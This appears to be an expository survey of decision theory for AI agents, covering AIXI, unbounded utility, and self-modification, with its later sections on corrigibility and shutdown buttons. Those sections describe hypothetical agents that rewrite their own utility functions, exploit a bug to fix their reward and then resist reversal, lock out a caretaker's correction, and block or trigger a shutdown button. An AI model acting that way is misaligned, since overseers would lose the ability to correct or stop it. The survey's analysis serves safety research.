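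The same example illustrates why some people think gaps put an agent at a disadvantage. Wentworth once argued that an agent that refuses to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, does nothing wrong. In *Why Not Subagents*, written with David Lorell, Wentworth takes this back and claims that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Suppose the caretaker will be offered either $X$ or $Y$, with equal probability. Refusing whichever one arrives gains nothing, while committing to accept it gains an expected 1 in both tidiness and safety. A caretaker who makes this commitment acts as if it had a complete preference that weights tidiness and safety equally.

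*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim and presents theorems showing that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. The example is a problem only for a caretaker who judges each offer separately when it arrives. A caretaker who compares whole policies in advance will accept the offers and keep the gap. If the caretaker can also randomise between policies, any policy that no other beats on both tidiness and safety will maximise some weighted sum of the two. But many weightings may be possible, and the caretaker's preferences don't determine which one to use.

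Gaps in preferences matter more for measuring performance than for avoiding exploitation. If one robot scores 8 for tidiness and 5 for safety, and another scores 6 and 7, this caretaker does not rank them, but giving each robot a single number would either rank them or make them tie. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such cases are common in ordinary life and that standard decision theory provides no guidance on them.

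The way researchers collect preferences can hide these cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who compare outputs to help train AI systems usually have to pick one, with no option to call the two incomparable. Someone who cannot compare them then answers inconsistently, and an observer who assumes complete preferences will mistake this for limited rationality. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incomplete and intransitive preferences together in data on choices under uncertainty, but most existing theories allow only one of the two. A model that allows both is possible in principle, but nobody has yet built one on a version of Independence or tested it on data.

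## Expected utility and the existence of a best policy

The agent controls its actions but the environment supplies the percepts, so a designer who has settled on one history utility function can't also dictate the history the agent will produce. The designer can only compare policies by their expected utility and look for the policy with the highest. This can fail because the expected utility may not exist, or because there may be no highest value even when every policy has an expected utility.

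### Calculating the value of a policy

For a run of fixed length, expected utility is a finite sum of each history's probability times its utility. For an endless run, it is an integral over infinite histories, because any particular infinite history usually has probability 0. The policy and the belief fix the probability of every finite opening, and these probabilities determine the probabilities of sets of infinite histories used in the integral.

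With a discounted sum, there is also a step-by-step method. Everitt and colleagues use two functions. The action value $Q^\pi(ha)$ is the expected discounted utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The value $V^\pi(h)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ also chooses the first action:

$$Q^\pi(ha) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid ha)\,\big[u(hae) + \gamma V^\pi(hae)\big], \qquad V^\pi(h) = Q^\pi(h\,\pi(h)).$$

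The optimal values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, are the highest that any policy can reach. They satisfy the same equations, except that $V^*(h)$ is the largest $Q^*(ha)$ over all actions $a$.

Suppose the caretaker who can live with one messy step but not two in a row also slightly dislikes a covered camera. A step earns 0.9 if the robot covers its camera. If the robot cleans, the step earns 0 when the last two percepts are both "messy" and 1 otherwise. The robot has two steps left, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The calculation starts from the last step.

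| First step | Value of cleaning at step 2 | Value of covering at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Messy | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.9 |

The robot should therefore clean again after a tidy step and cover its camera after a messy one. With these values in hand, the first step is a short calculation:

$$Q^*(\text{clean}) = 0.8\,(1 + 0.9 \times 1) + 0.2\,(1 + 0.9 \times 0.9) = 1.882,$$
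$$Q^*(\text{cover}) = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8.$$

Cleaning first is better. The best fixed plan, cleaning twice whatever happens, is worth only 1.864. The robot gains the difference by reacting to its first percept, which is why we maximise over policies rather than lists of actions.

An endless run has no last step to start from. In this example, however, the future depends only on whether the latest percept was "tidy" or "messy", so there are just two unknown values. If the robot cleans after "tidy" and covers after "messy", they satisfy

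$$V_{\text{tidy}} = 1 + 0.9\,(0.8\,V_{\text{tidy}} + 0.2\,V_{\text{messy}}), \qquad V_{\text{messy}} = 0.9 + 0.9\,V_{\text{tidy}},$$

which gives 9.85 and 9.76. Cleaning once after "messy" would lower the second value to 9.65, and covering once after "tidy" would lower the first to 9.76. With discounting, a policy that no single change of action can improve is optimal, so this one is. In a general environment every history has its own unknown value, and a program can only look ahead a certain number of steps and ignore the small discounted remainder.

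### Unbounded utility

Under the standard assumption, the total utility of a history can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy has a finite expected utility. Without a limit like this, the expected utility can be infinite or undefined.

Suppose the robot has a display that can show any whole number, and the robot's utility is the first number that appears. The robot believes that the display will show 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. The sum would converge if large numbers were improbable enough, but in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc proves that an agent can't make them so if it gives every computable environment a nonzero probability.

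The proof assumes that the agent assigns nonzero probability to every computable environment, and that a program can calculate a lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. For instance, the environment described by the $i$-th program might have a probability of at least $2^{-i}$. The utility function depends only on percepts and is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number, a program can inspect finite openings of the percept sequence and find one that guarantees more utility than that number.

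The argument relies on short programs that print enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before it halts. No computable function stays above $B$ forever. If one did, a program could compute that function at its own position in the list and print something larger. For each program that prints a number, there is a computable environment that fits everything the agent has seen and then delivers percepts worth at least that number. The lower bound on this environment's probability shrinks only at a computable rate, while $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility.

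These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same terms to every policy's expected utility. If utility is computably unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it is also computably unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose a policy in either case. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), showed similarly that, for single inputs to an unknown environment, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

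De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. An agent could consider fewer environments, at the risk of leaving out the true one. Its utility function could depend on more than percepts, in which case the proof doesn't apply, though a similar one might. The utility function could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a percept sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility has no upper limit but its expected value is finite, because sequences with high utility require long programs, which have low probability. The simplest option is to bound the utility function. However, a bounded function can't represent the view that twice as much of something is always twice as good, because further gains must eventually add almost no utility.

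### A bounded utility with no best policy

Boundedness guarantees that every policy has a score, but not that some policy has the highest score. Wyeth and Hutter show this with almost the same rewards that kept the agent with a two-step horizon waiting forever. Suppose the robot has a button that gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if first pressed at step $t$, with no discounting. Waiting one more step before pressing always increases the reward, but a robot that waits forever gets 0. Policies can therefore score arbitrarily close to 1, but none can reach it.

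Unlike the earlier agent, this robot has consistent preferences. The problem is that its utility function, like the one for the lost ring, isn't continuous. Discounting removes this problem.

A designer could also accept a policy whose expected utility is close to the upper limit. Pressing at step 100 comes within 0.01 of it. But if pressing the button at step $t$ gave a utility of $t$ instead of $1 - 1/t$, utility would have no upper limit, so no policy could be nearly optimal.

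### Why continuity is enough

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy exists when the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the distant future contributes almost nothing to the total. They define the distance between two policies as $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first step at which the policies differ on some history, so policies that agree until a late step are close.

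The proof needs this space to be compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. For the robot, we can construct that policy directly, starting from a sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit. The robot has only two actions, so infinitely many of these policies start with the same one, and we keep only those. There are only four one-step histories, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on what to do after each of them. We keep those and repeat the step for two-step histories, and so on. The actions on which the remaining policies agree at each stage make up a complete policy, $\pi^*$.

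For any $n$, some policy in the original sequence agrees with $\pi^*$ for the first $n$ steps and has a value as close to the upper limit as required. If utility is continuous, policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values. The value of $\pi^*$ therefore equals the upper limit.

The button example shows where the argument needs continuity. The policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on also converge to a policy, "never press". Their values rise towards 1, but the value of "never press" is 0.

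The finiteness of the action and percept sets also matters. If the robot could choose at the first step from infinitely many buttons, with the $n$-th yielding $1 - 1/n$, it would again have no best choice, even though this example doesn't involve waiting. Lattimore and Hutter say that without finite sets one would have to settle for nearly optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues need an extra argument because their agents can choose from an infinite set of self-modifications. When the sets are finite, continuity also makes utility bounded, so it covers both requirements. De Blanc's result does not contradict this, because he allows any whole number as a percept, which makes the set of percepts infinite.

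A policy that is best from the start may still do badly on histories it never reaches. Choosing an action with the highest $Q^*$ after each history gives a policy that is best from every history. Several actions may tie, so "the best policy" often means any of several policies with the same value.

### AIXI

Everything so far takes the belief as given, and "best" means best according to that belief. AIXI is a proposal for which belief to use when the agent knows almost nothing about its environment. For a run of $m$ steps, Hutter writes its action at step $k$ in one line:

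$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ is a possible environment that takes actions and returns percepts. The last sum runs over all programs that would return exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums do the same backward calculation as in the robot's two steps, with one maximum for each action and one average for each percept.

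AIXI learns by eliminating programs whose output doesn't match its percepts. Suppose a 10-bit program always returns "tidy" and a 13-bit program alternates between "tidy" and "messy". The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one, but it drops out of the sum at the first "messy" percept. Random environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

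One can also write AIXI's belief as a weighted average of environments, $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$. Hutter and others usually set the weight $w_\nu$ to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$.

The Legg–Hutter score is a measure of intelligence built on the same weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but that doesn't guarantee it does well in the environment it is actually in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that some choices of the weights $w_\nu$ prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, even though every environment in the class gets some weight. Making the agent explore can help. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment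 at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

Wyeth and Hutter keep AIXI's belief and replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. A best policy still exists, by essentially the argument above. But to define the expected utility, they first have to decide what utility to assign to a history that stops.

### Histories that stop

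Some programs go into an endless loop and never return another percept. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. AIXI's belief must therefore include them, so its probabilities for the next percept can add to less than 1. For example, after some history, an environment may give "tidy" a probability of 0.7 and "messy" a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.1 unassigned. A probability distribution with such gaps is called a semimeasure.

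The original definition of AIXI for endless runs counts rewards only from histories that never stop. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this can make the agent choose the worse action. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original definition gives the first action a value of 0, because its history ends, so the agent takes $\varepsilon$. The recursive definition of value at the start of this section counts each reward when it arrives, so it ranks the first action higher.

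#### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, under the recursive definition, each policy has the same value as it would in an ordinary environment where death leads to a state in which the reward is always 0.

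That 0 stays the same when the designer changes the scale of the rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot has a switch that ends its run. If "tidy" earns a reward of 1 and "messy" earns 0, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ always cleaning is worth 8 and using the switch is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward keeps all endless runs in the same order, but cleaning is now worth $-2$ and using the switch is still worth 0, so the robot switches itself off at once. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are never negative and some alternative has positive value, but seeks certain death whenever it can when rewards are negative.

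They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find out how. They also admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself.

An agent that has to learn its environment has a further problem, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe environment and to a risky one that is identical except for a 10% chance of ending at each step. After the agent survives $n$ steps, the odds of the risky environment are $0.9^n$ to 1. After 20 steps, its probability has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if the agent is actually in it. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never rise, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 in the long run. The long-run result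 has little relevance to an agent that faces a constant 10% risk, since it has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 steps. The falling odds matter more in practice, because they affect every agent that has survived so far.

If an agent avoids an action because it estimates the risk to be high, that estimate won't change. For example, an agent that never steps off a cliff has the same experience whether or not the fall would be fatal.

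#### Missing probability as ignorance

When a program stops, it may mean only that its prediction failed and the real environment continues. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next, so any continuation is possible.

On this reading, a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. To score a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility function $f$ that is never negative is

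$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db.$$

For each level $b$, the formula takes the probability that the belief definitely assigns to runs worth at least $b$. The missing probability counts only if every possible continuation would reach that level. The result is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. It also equals the expected utility when each history that stops is given the score $\ell(h)$ from the section on adding up utility, which assumes the worst possible continuation.

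If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so ignorance and death give the same value. The two values differ in the environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent takes action 2, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

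Always taking action 1 is worth $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. When missing probability means death, the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = 2 \times \frac{1/4}{1 - 1/4} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so the safe action is better.

Under ignorance, a stopped history continues in the worst possible way, but the lowest reward in this environment is 1. Always taking action 2 therefore guarantees 1 at every step, which contributes 1 to the value. It also brings an extra 1 at each step that the environment is sure to provide, which contributes $\sum_t 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = 1/3$. The total is 4/3, so the perilous action is the better one. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than 2/3.

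The table adds two other treatments, the original definition of AIXI and Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the remaining percepts so that they add up to 1.

| Treatment of a history that stops | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It counts for nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Death: it keeps its rewards so far | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance: the worst continuation follows | 1 | 4/3 |
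| Normalisation: ignore the chance of stopping | 1 | 2 |

The environment and the rewards are the same in every row, and the best policy depends on the treatment.

A clear advantage of the ignorance reading is that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. If "messy" gives a reward of $-1$ and "tidy" gives 0, the worst continuation after the robot uses its switch is an endless mess, worth $-10$. Cleaning is worth $-2$, so the robot keeps cleaning, as it does on the original scale. But the worst continuation depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list for the perilous environment also included a reward of 0 that no action ever produced, the value of always taking action 2 would fall from 4/3 to 2/3, and the safe action would be better again.

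Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they would welcome a well-founded way to redistribute the missing probability. If some of that probability is a risk of death, a designer can assign utilities to histories that end as well as to endless ones. A best policy still exists as long as the utility function is continuous over both kinds of history. Such a function may assign death a higher utility than the worst continuation, as happens with negative rewards. In that case, no Choquet integral of the utility of endless histories gives the same values.

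### What a computer can calculate

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its belief. Suppose that some program did calculate AIXI's actions. Someone could then build an environment that runs the same program and gives reward 0 for as long as the agent's actions match the program's output. After the first departure, it gives reward 1 at every step. This environment is computable, so AIXI's belief gives it some weight $w$. As AIXI follows its policy, it learns that it will keep getting 0, and the value it expects eventually falls below $w$. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen, and departing from the policy must be worth at least $w$. AIXI's policy is therefore not the best by its own belief, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

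A weaker requirement is limit computability, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for an ideal agent, because a theory that no computer could approximate would not guide practical work. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but the 2015 results show that the original version for endless runs is not limit computable for some universal machines.

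Two obstacles keep AIXI from being limit computable. The first is the original definition's restriction to histories that never stop, which the recursive definition avoids. The second is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, but confirming the tie would mean comparing infinitely many digits. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't need to confirm it. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with both changes is limit computable. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards 0 over time, so the agent loses very little value. Leike has similar results for the knowledge-seeking agents over finite horizons.

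Most of the difficulty comes from the agent's belief about its environment rather than the maximisation. If the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and never stops, and the discounting is computable, an ordinary program can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by looking far enough ahead. The cleaning robot meets these conditions.

For general utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter study lower semicomputability, a property weaker than computability but stronger than limit computability. A value is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value. They prove that the value of the best policy under the ignorance reading is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable, and the environment's probabilities are also lower semicomputable.

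The estimates rise because they are pessimistic. As a program runs candidate environments for longer, it finds new percepts, and some of the missing probability moves to actual continuations. The estimate already gave that probability the worst possible value, so it can't go down. Under the death reading with negative rewards, a new continuation can be worse than death, so the estimate may fall and the value is not lower semicomputable in general. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result doesn't improve on the limit-computable approximation of AIXI, though it can help prove that a computable relative, AIXItl, converges.

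AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, allows programs of any length but writes them in a language in which every program is certain to finish. The agent can then calculate the value of each action to any precision. Ties are still an obstacle, so Katayama adds small random amounts to the prior probabilities, which gives exact ties probability 0 and makes the choice of action computable with probability 1. Using such a language narrows the agent's belief, because no language whose programs all finish can describe every computable environment.

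## The true utility function as the measure of performance

The calculations so far have used one utility function, but there can be three. The first represents what the caretaker wants from the robot, such as a tidy floor. The second is the initial utility function, $u_1$, which a designer gives the robot and which may express the caretaker's wish well or badly. The third is a different function, $u_t$, which the robot may later maximise if it can rewrite its own code. Whichever we call the true utility function becomes the standard for judging the agent, so which agent performs best depends on that choice.

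### The initial function as a yardstick

Everitt and colleagues choose the initial function. In their definition, the performance of an agent that starts with the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,u_1(h_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation covers the histories the agent would really produce. If it switches to a new policy at step 5, the new policy supplies the actions from step 6 onwards, but $u_1$ still does the scoring.

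Measuring performance with a fixed utility function keeps an agent from improving its score by changing what counts as good. If the robot's current function determined its score, a robot that gave every history a utility of 1 would score perfectly even if it left the floor dirty. Under the fixed function $u_1$, its performance depends on what it does after the change, so one can prove theorems about which changes are harmful.

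The definition assumes that $u_1$ matches what people want. It also uses the agent's own beliefs for its probabilities, so a misinformed agent can score well. Suppose one robot knows that cleaning keeps the room tidy 80% of the time. It cleans, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it scores 8. Another robot is certain, whatever it observes, that waiting keeps the room tidy 95% of the time. It waits forever and scores 9.5. If waiting keeps the room tidy only 30% of the time, the second robot's actual utility will be about 3.

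The definition can therefore compare policies under one belief, but not agents with different beliefs. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AIXI is optimal only under its own prior. Someone who knew the true environment could score agents using its probabilities instead, which would give the misinformed robot a 3. But an agent can plan only with the belief it has, so one that plans well may still score badly on this measure.

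### What the designer wants

Bowling and colleagues call goals "objective" when the standard lies outside the agent. The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may include things the agent can't observe, and preferences between histories of those observations. If the preferences satisfy the five axioms, the Markov reward theorem applies as before, with a reward and a discount for each of the designer's observations. The designer calculates the reward at each step, multiplies it by the discounts so far, and sends the result to the agent.

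This handles the case where a sheet covers the robot's lens, because a caretaker who sees a messy floor sends a reward of 0 whatever the camera shows. If the floor is tidy at step 3, the caretaker sends a reward of 0.81.

The standard is still a function of someone's observations, so dirt that the robot sweeps under the rug doesn't count until the caretaker lifts the rug. The robot also receives the reward as part of its percept, which gives a capable robot a reason to tamper with the reward.

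If the designer instead writes a utility function into the agent, any mismatch with the designer's wishes matters more as the agent gets better at maximising. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this in *Embedded Agency* under the name of Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In one of their examples, the true quality of an option varies around 0 with a variance of 1, and a faulty measurement adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. If two cleaning plans measure 11 and −8, their true qualities are almost certainly 1 and 2, so choosing the higher measurement gives the worse plan.

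Someone who knows how the measurement goes wrong can correct for it, as in this example. Other failures are harder to correct. A measure may follow the goal closely in ordinary conditions but diverge from it in the extreme cases that a strong optimiser finds. Raising the measure may not advance the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Another agent may manipulate the measure. The assumption that $u_1$ captures what people want is therefore least reliable for the capable agents that the theory is about.

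### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt and colleagues set that problem aside and ask whether an agent will stay faithful to $u_1$. In their model, each action combines an ordinary action, such as "clean", with a choice of the policy or utility function to use at the next step, which can be the current one. The agent can make any change at any time, which overstates what real machines can do. But an agent that refrains from modifying itself when it has every opportunity would also refrain with fewer opportunities.

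Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so an agent can act differently as it gains experience while following the same policy. Self-modification replaces the policy itself, as when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. It can also happen by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

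The agent selects a new policy by name, for example by giving the text of a program. It can't choose among all policies, because some have no name. Histories now include earlier choices of policy, and a policy must specify an action for every history, so there are always more policies than names. Everitt and colleagues prove that a best policy still exists, and that one can assume it has a name.

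Choosing a utility function offers almost as much freedom. For any policy, there is a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function will follow the policy.

Another assumption of the model is that beliefs and utility functions do not depend on the record of self-modifications. Rewriting code therefore never earns or loses utility in itself, and never directly changes what the agent will observe.

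Suppose the robot's initial utility function gives 1 for a "tidy" percept if the history does not contain "cover", and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Cleaning forever has a value of 8. The robot could also clean once and, in the same step, change its utility function to the constant 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value such a change.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of rewriting | Value of never rewriting |
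|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever is then in force | 0.8 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function so that every future step has a utility of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, whatever its history. No policy can get more than 1 per step, so no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and always choosing the constant function reaches this limit. The result would still hold if the agent correctly predicted how the change would affect its later actions, since those steps would also have a utility of 1.

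After the rewrite, the robot has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it covers its camera from then on, its performance under $u_1$ is 0.8, all of which comes from the first step. If it chooses at random between cleaning and covering, its performance is about 1.45.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and uses this to set its utility function to 1. It then needs only to prevent anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about its own survival and is hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which of these would happen.

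The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a rewrite will affect its behaviour. The robot expects to go on cleaning by its present policy and judges the result by its present function, so it values both options at 8. The theorem for this agent compares two policies that are identical except for one self-modification. Beliefs, utility functions and policies do not depend on the record of modifications, so the agent predicts the same future under both policies and assigns them the same value. It therefore sees no reason to avoid a disastrous change, and may make one. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers assumed that actions could never affect the agent itself.

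The realistic agent predicts that the rewritten robot will cover its camera, judges that outcome by $u_1$, and keeps cleaning. By the theorem, if the initial policy is best by the realistic value, every policy the agent later adopts also chooses actions that are best by $u_1$.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the policy in force at step $t$ acts optimally but hands over to a new policy that would act badly after some percept. Because the belief gives every percept a positive probability, the possible bad actions lower the expected utility of the handover. Keeping the initial policy would have been strictly better, which contradicts the assumption of optimality. So the new policy must act well after every percept, and the same argument applies at the next step. The agent may still adopt a policy that would act badly after actions the agent never takes, but this does not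 reduce its performance.

Realistic agents perform well almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues admit, because realistic value and performance are the same quantity. Their theorem also shows that no best policy can drift away from $u_1$ through a series of changes. Hibbard had proved a similar result, which also covers changes to the agent's discounting. It assumes that the agent modifies itself only when this strictly increases its value, on the grounds that there is no point in making an effort for no improvement. But an ignorant agent could follow the same rule, so the result doesn't distinguish realistic agents from ignorant ones. The later theorem lets the realistic agent break ties in any way.

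The theorem also means that designers don't have to penalise self-modification. A penalty could block useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same decisions. It would be hard to write a penalty that allowed only these useful changes.

The theorem covers only changes to the agent's policy or utility function. A realistic chess player would not set its utility to 1, because it would then win fewer games, but it might still alter the chess program to receive the reward without winning.

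### When the initial function is wrong

A realistic agent protects $u_1$ whether or not $u_1$ is right. Suppose the robot can turn its camera towards a clean wall, which is allowed under $u_1$, and doing so forever is worth 10. The caretaker notices that the floor is now tidy only 30% of the time, and comes to install a corrected function that will make the robot clean again. Under $u_1$, cleaning is worth only 8. If the robot can lock the door, it will, because spending one step that earns nothing and then facing the wall again is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

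The robot that locks the door outperforms the one that accepts the correction, 9 to 8, under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Locking the door is worth 3 to a caretaker who values a tidy floor, and accepting the correction is worth 8.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that almost any agent that maximises expected utility has this incentive, even if it understands that its designers meant to give it a different goal. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its designers' attempts to correct it. It also doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures, and makes sure the designers can still correct any new agents it creates.

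Soares and colleagues consider a penalty for locking the door an unsatisfactory way to make the robot corrigible, because the robot would still gain from avoiding the correction and would therefore search for a method the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They argue that designers should not build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search would fail.

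#### The price of a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study a simple kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent takes one action, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action. If nobody pressed the button, its utility is given by its normal function $U_N$. If somebody did, its utility is a fixed amount $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else, and the difficulty is choosing $c$.

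Suppose normal operation is worth 8 to the robot and the chance of a press is 50%. For a cost of 1, the robot can block the button and reduce the chance to 10%, or interfere with it and raise the chance to 90%. The three options are worth

$$\text{leave: } 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5c, \qquad \text{block: } 0.9 \times 7 + 0.1c, \qquad \text{cause: } 0.1 \times 7 + 0.9c.$$

The robot prefers blocking to leaving the button alone if $c$ is below 5.75, and prefers causing a press if $c$ is above 8.25. In between, it leaves the button alone. But if interfering lowers utility by only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to between about 7.98 and 8.00. The designer must then know almost exactly how much utility the robot expects from normal operation, and that amount changes as the robot learns. For example, a robot that won a lottery would have more to lose by shutting down.

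A method called utility indifference adjusts $c$ automatically. It gives the agent as much for shutting down as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent's expected utility for a first action $a_1$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$$

whether or not someone presses the button. The agent won't pay anything to change the chance of a press, and it does shut down when somebody presses the button. Before that, it acts as though a press were impossible.

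This causes new problems. An agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery respond to the button too. The agent can also benefit from "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so this plan is worth 10. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known utility function met all their requirements.

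#### Later attempts

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single stream of rewards can do so across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophic states give positive rewards, and the agent can rewire itself to receive more than twice the highest ordinary reward. A reward maximiser therefore has reasons to stay on and to rewire itself. The reason to rewire applies only if the agent counts the new rewards, as a hedonistic agent does. A realistic agent would not rewire itself for them, but would still prefer a rewarded catastrophe to shutting down.

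Nayebi proposes five utility functions in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on the task can't outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round model, the best policy always waits for the human's decision. The weighted sum gives one number for each history, so it is an ordinary history utility function, but its most heavily weighted term rewards the agent for waiting, whatever the human then decides. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever stop being corrigible.

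*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the agent's goal part of the state of the world, so that events can change it. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty, so locking the door to prevent an update has no advantage over refusing it. The agent is then given a new goal, which immediately rewards each action with the value it would have had under the old goal if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent accepts them.

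Suppose cleaning while refusing updates is worth 8 under the old goal, and locking the door before cleaning is worth 7.2. Under the new goal, the robot gets $8+\delta$ for cleaning and accepting updates, 8 for cleaning and refusing them, and at most $7.2+\delta$ for locking the door, so it cleans and accepts updates. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and loses no performance before the first update signal. The proof requires that the old goal places no value on having a particular goal for its own sake, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

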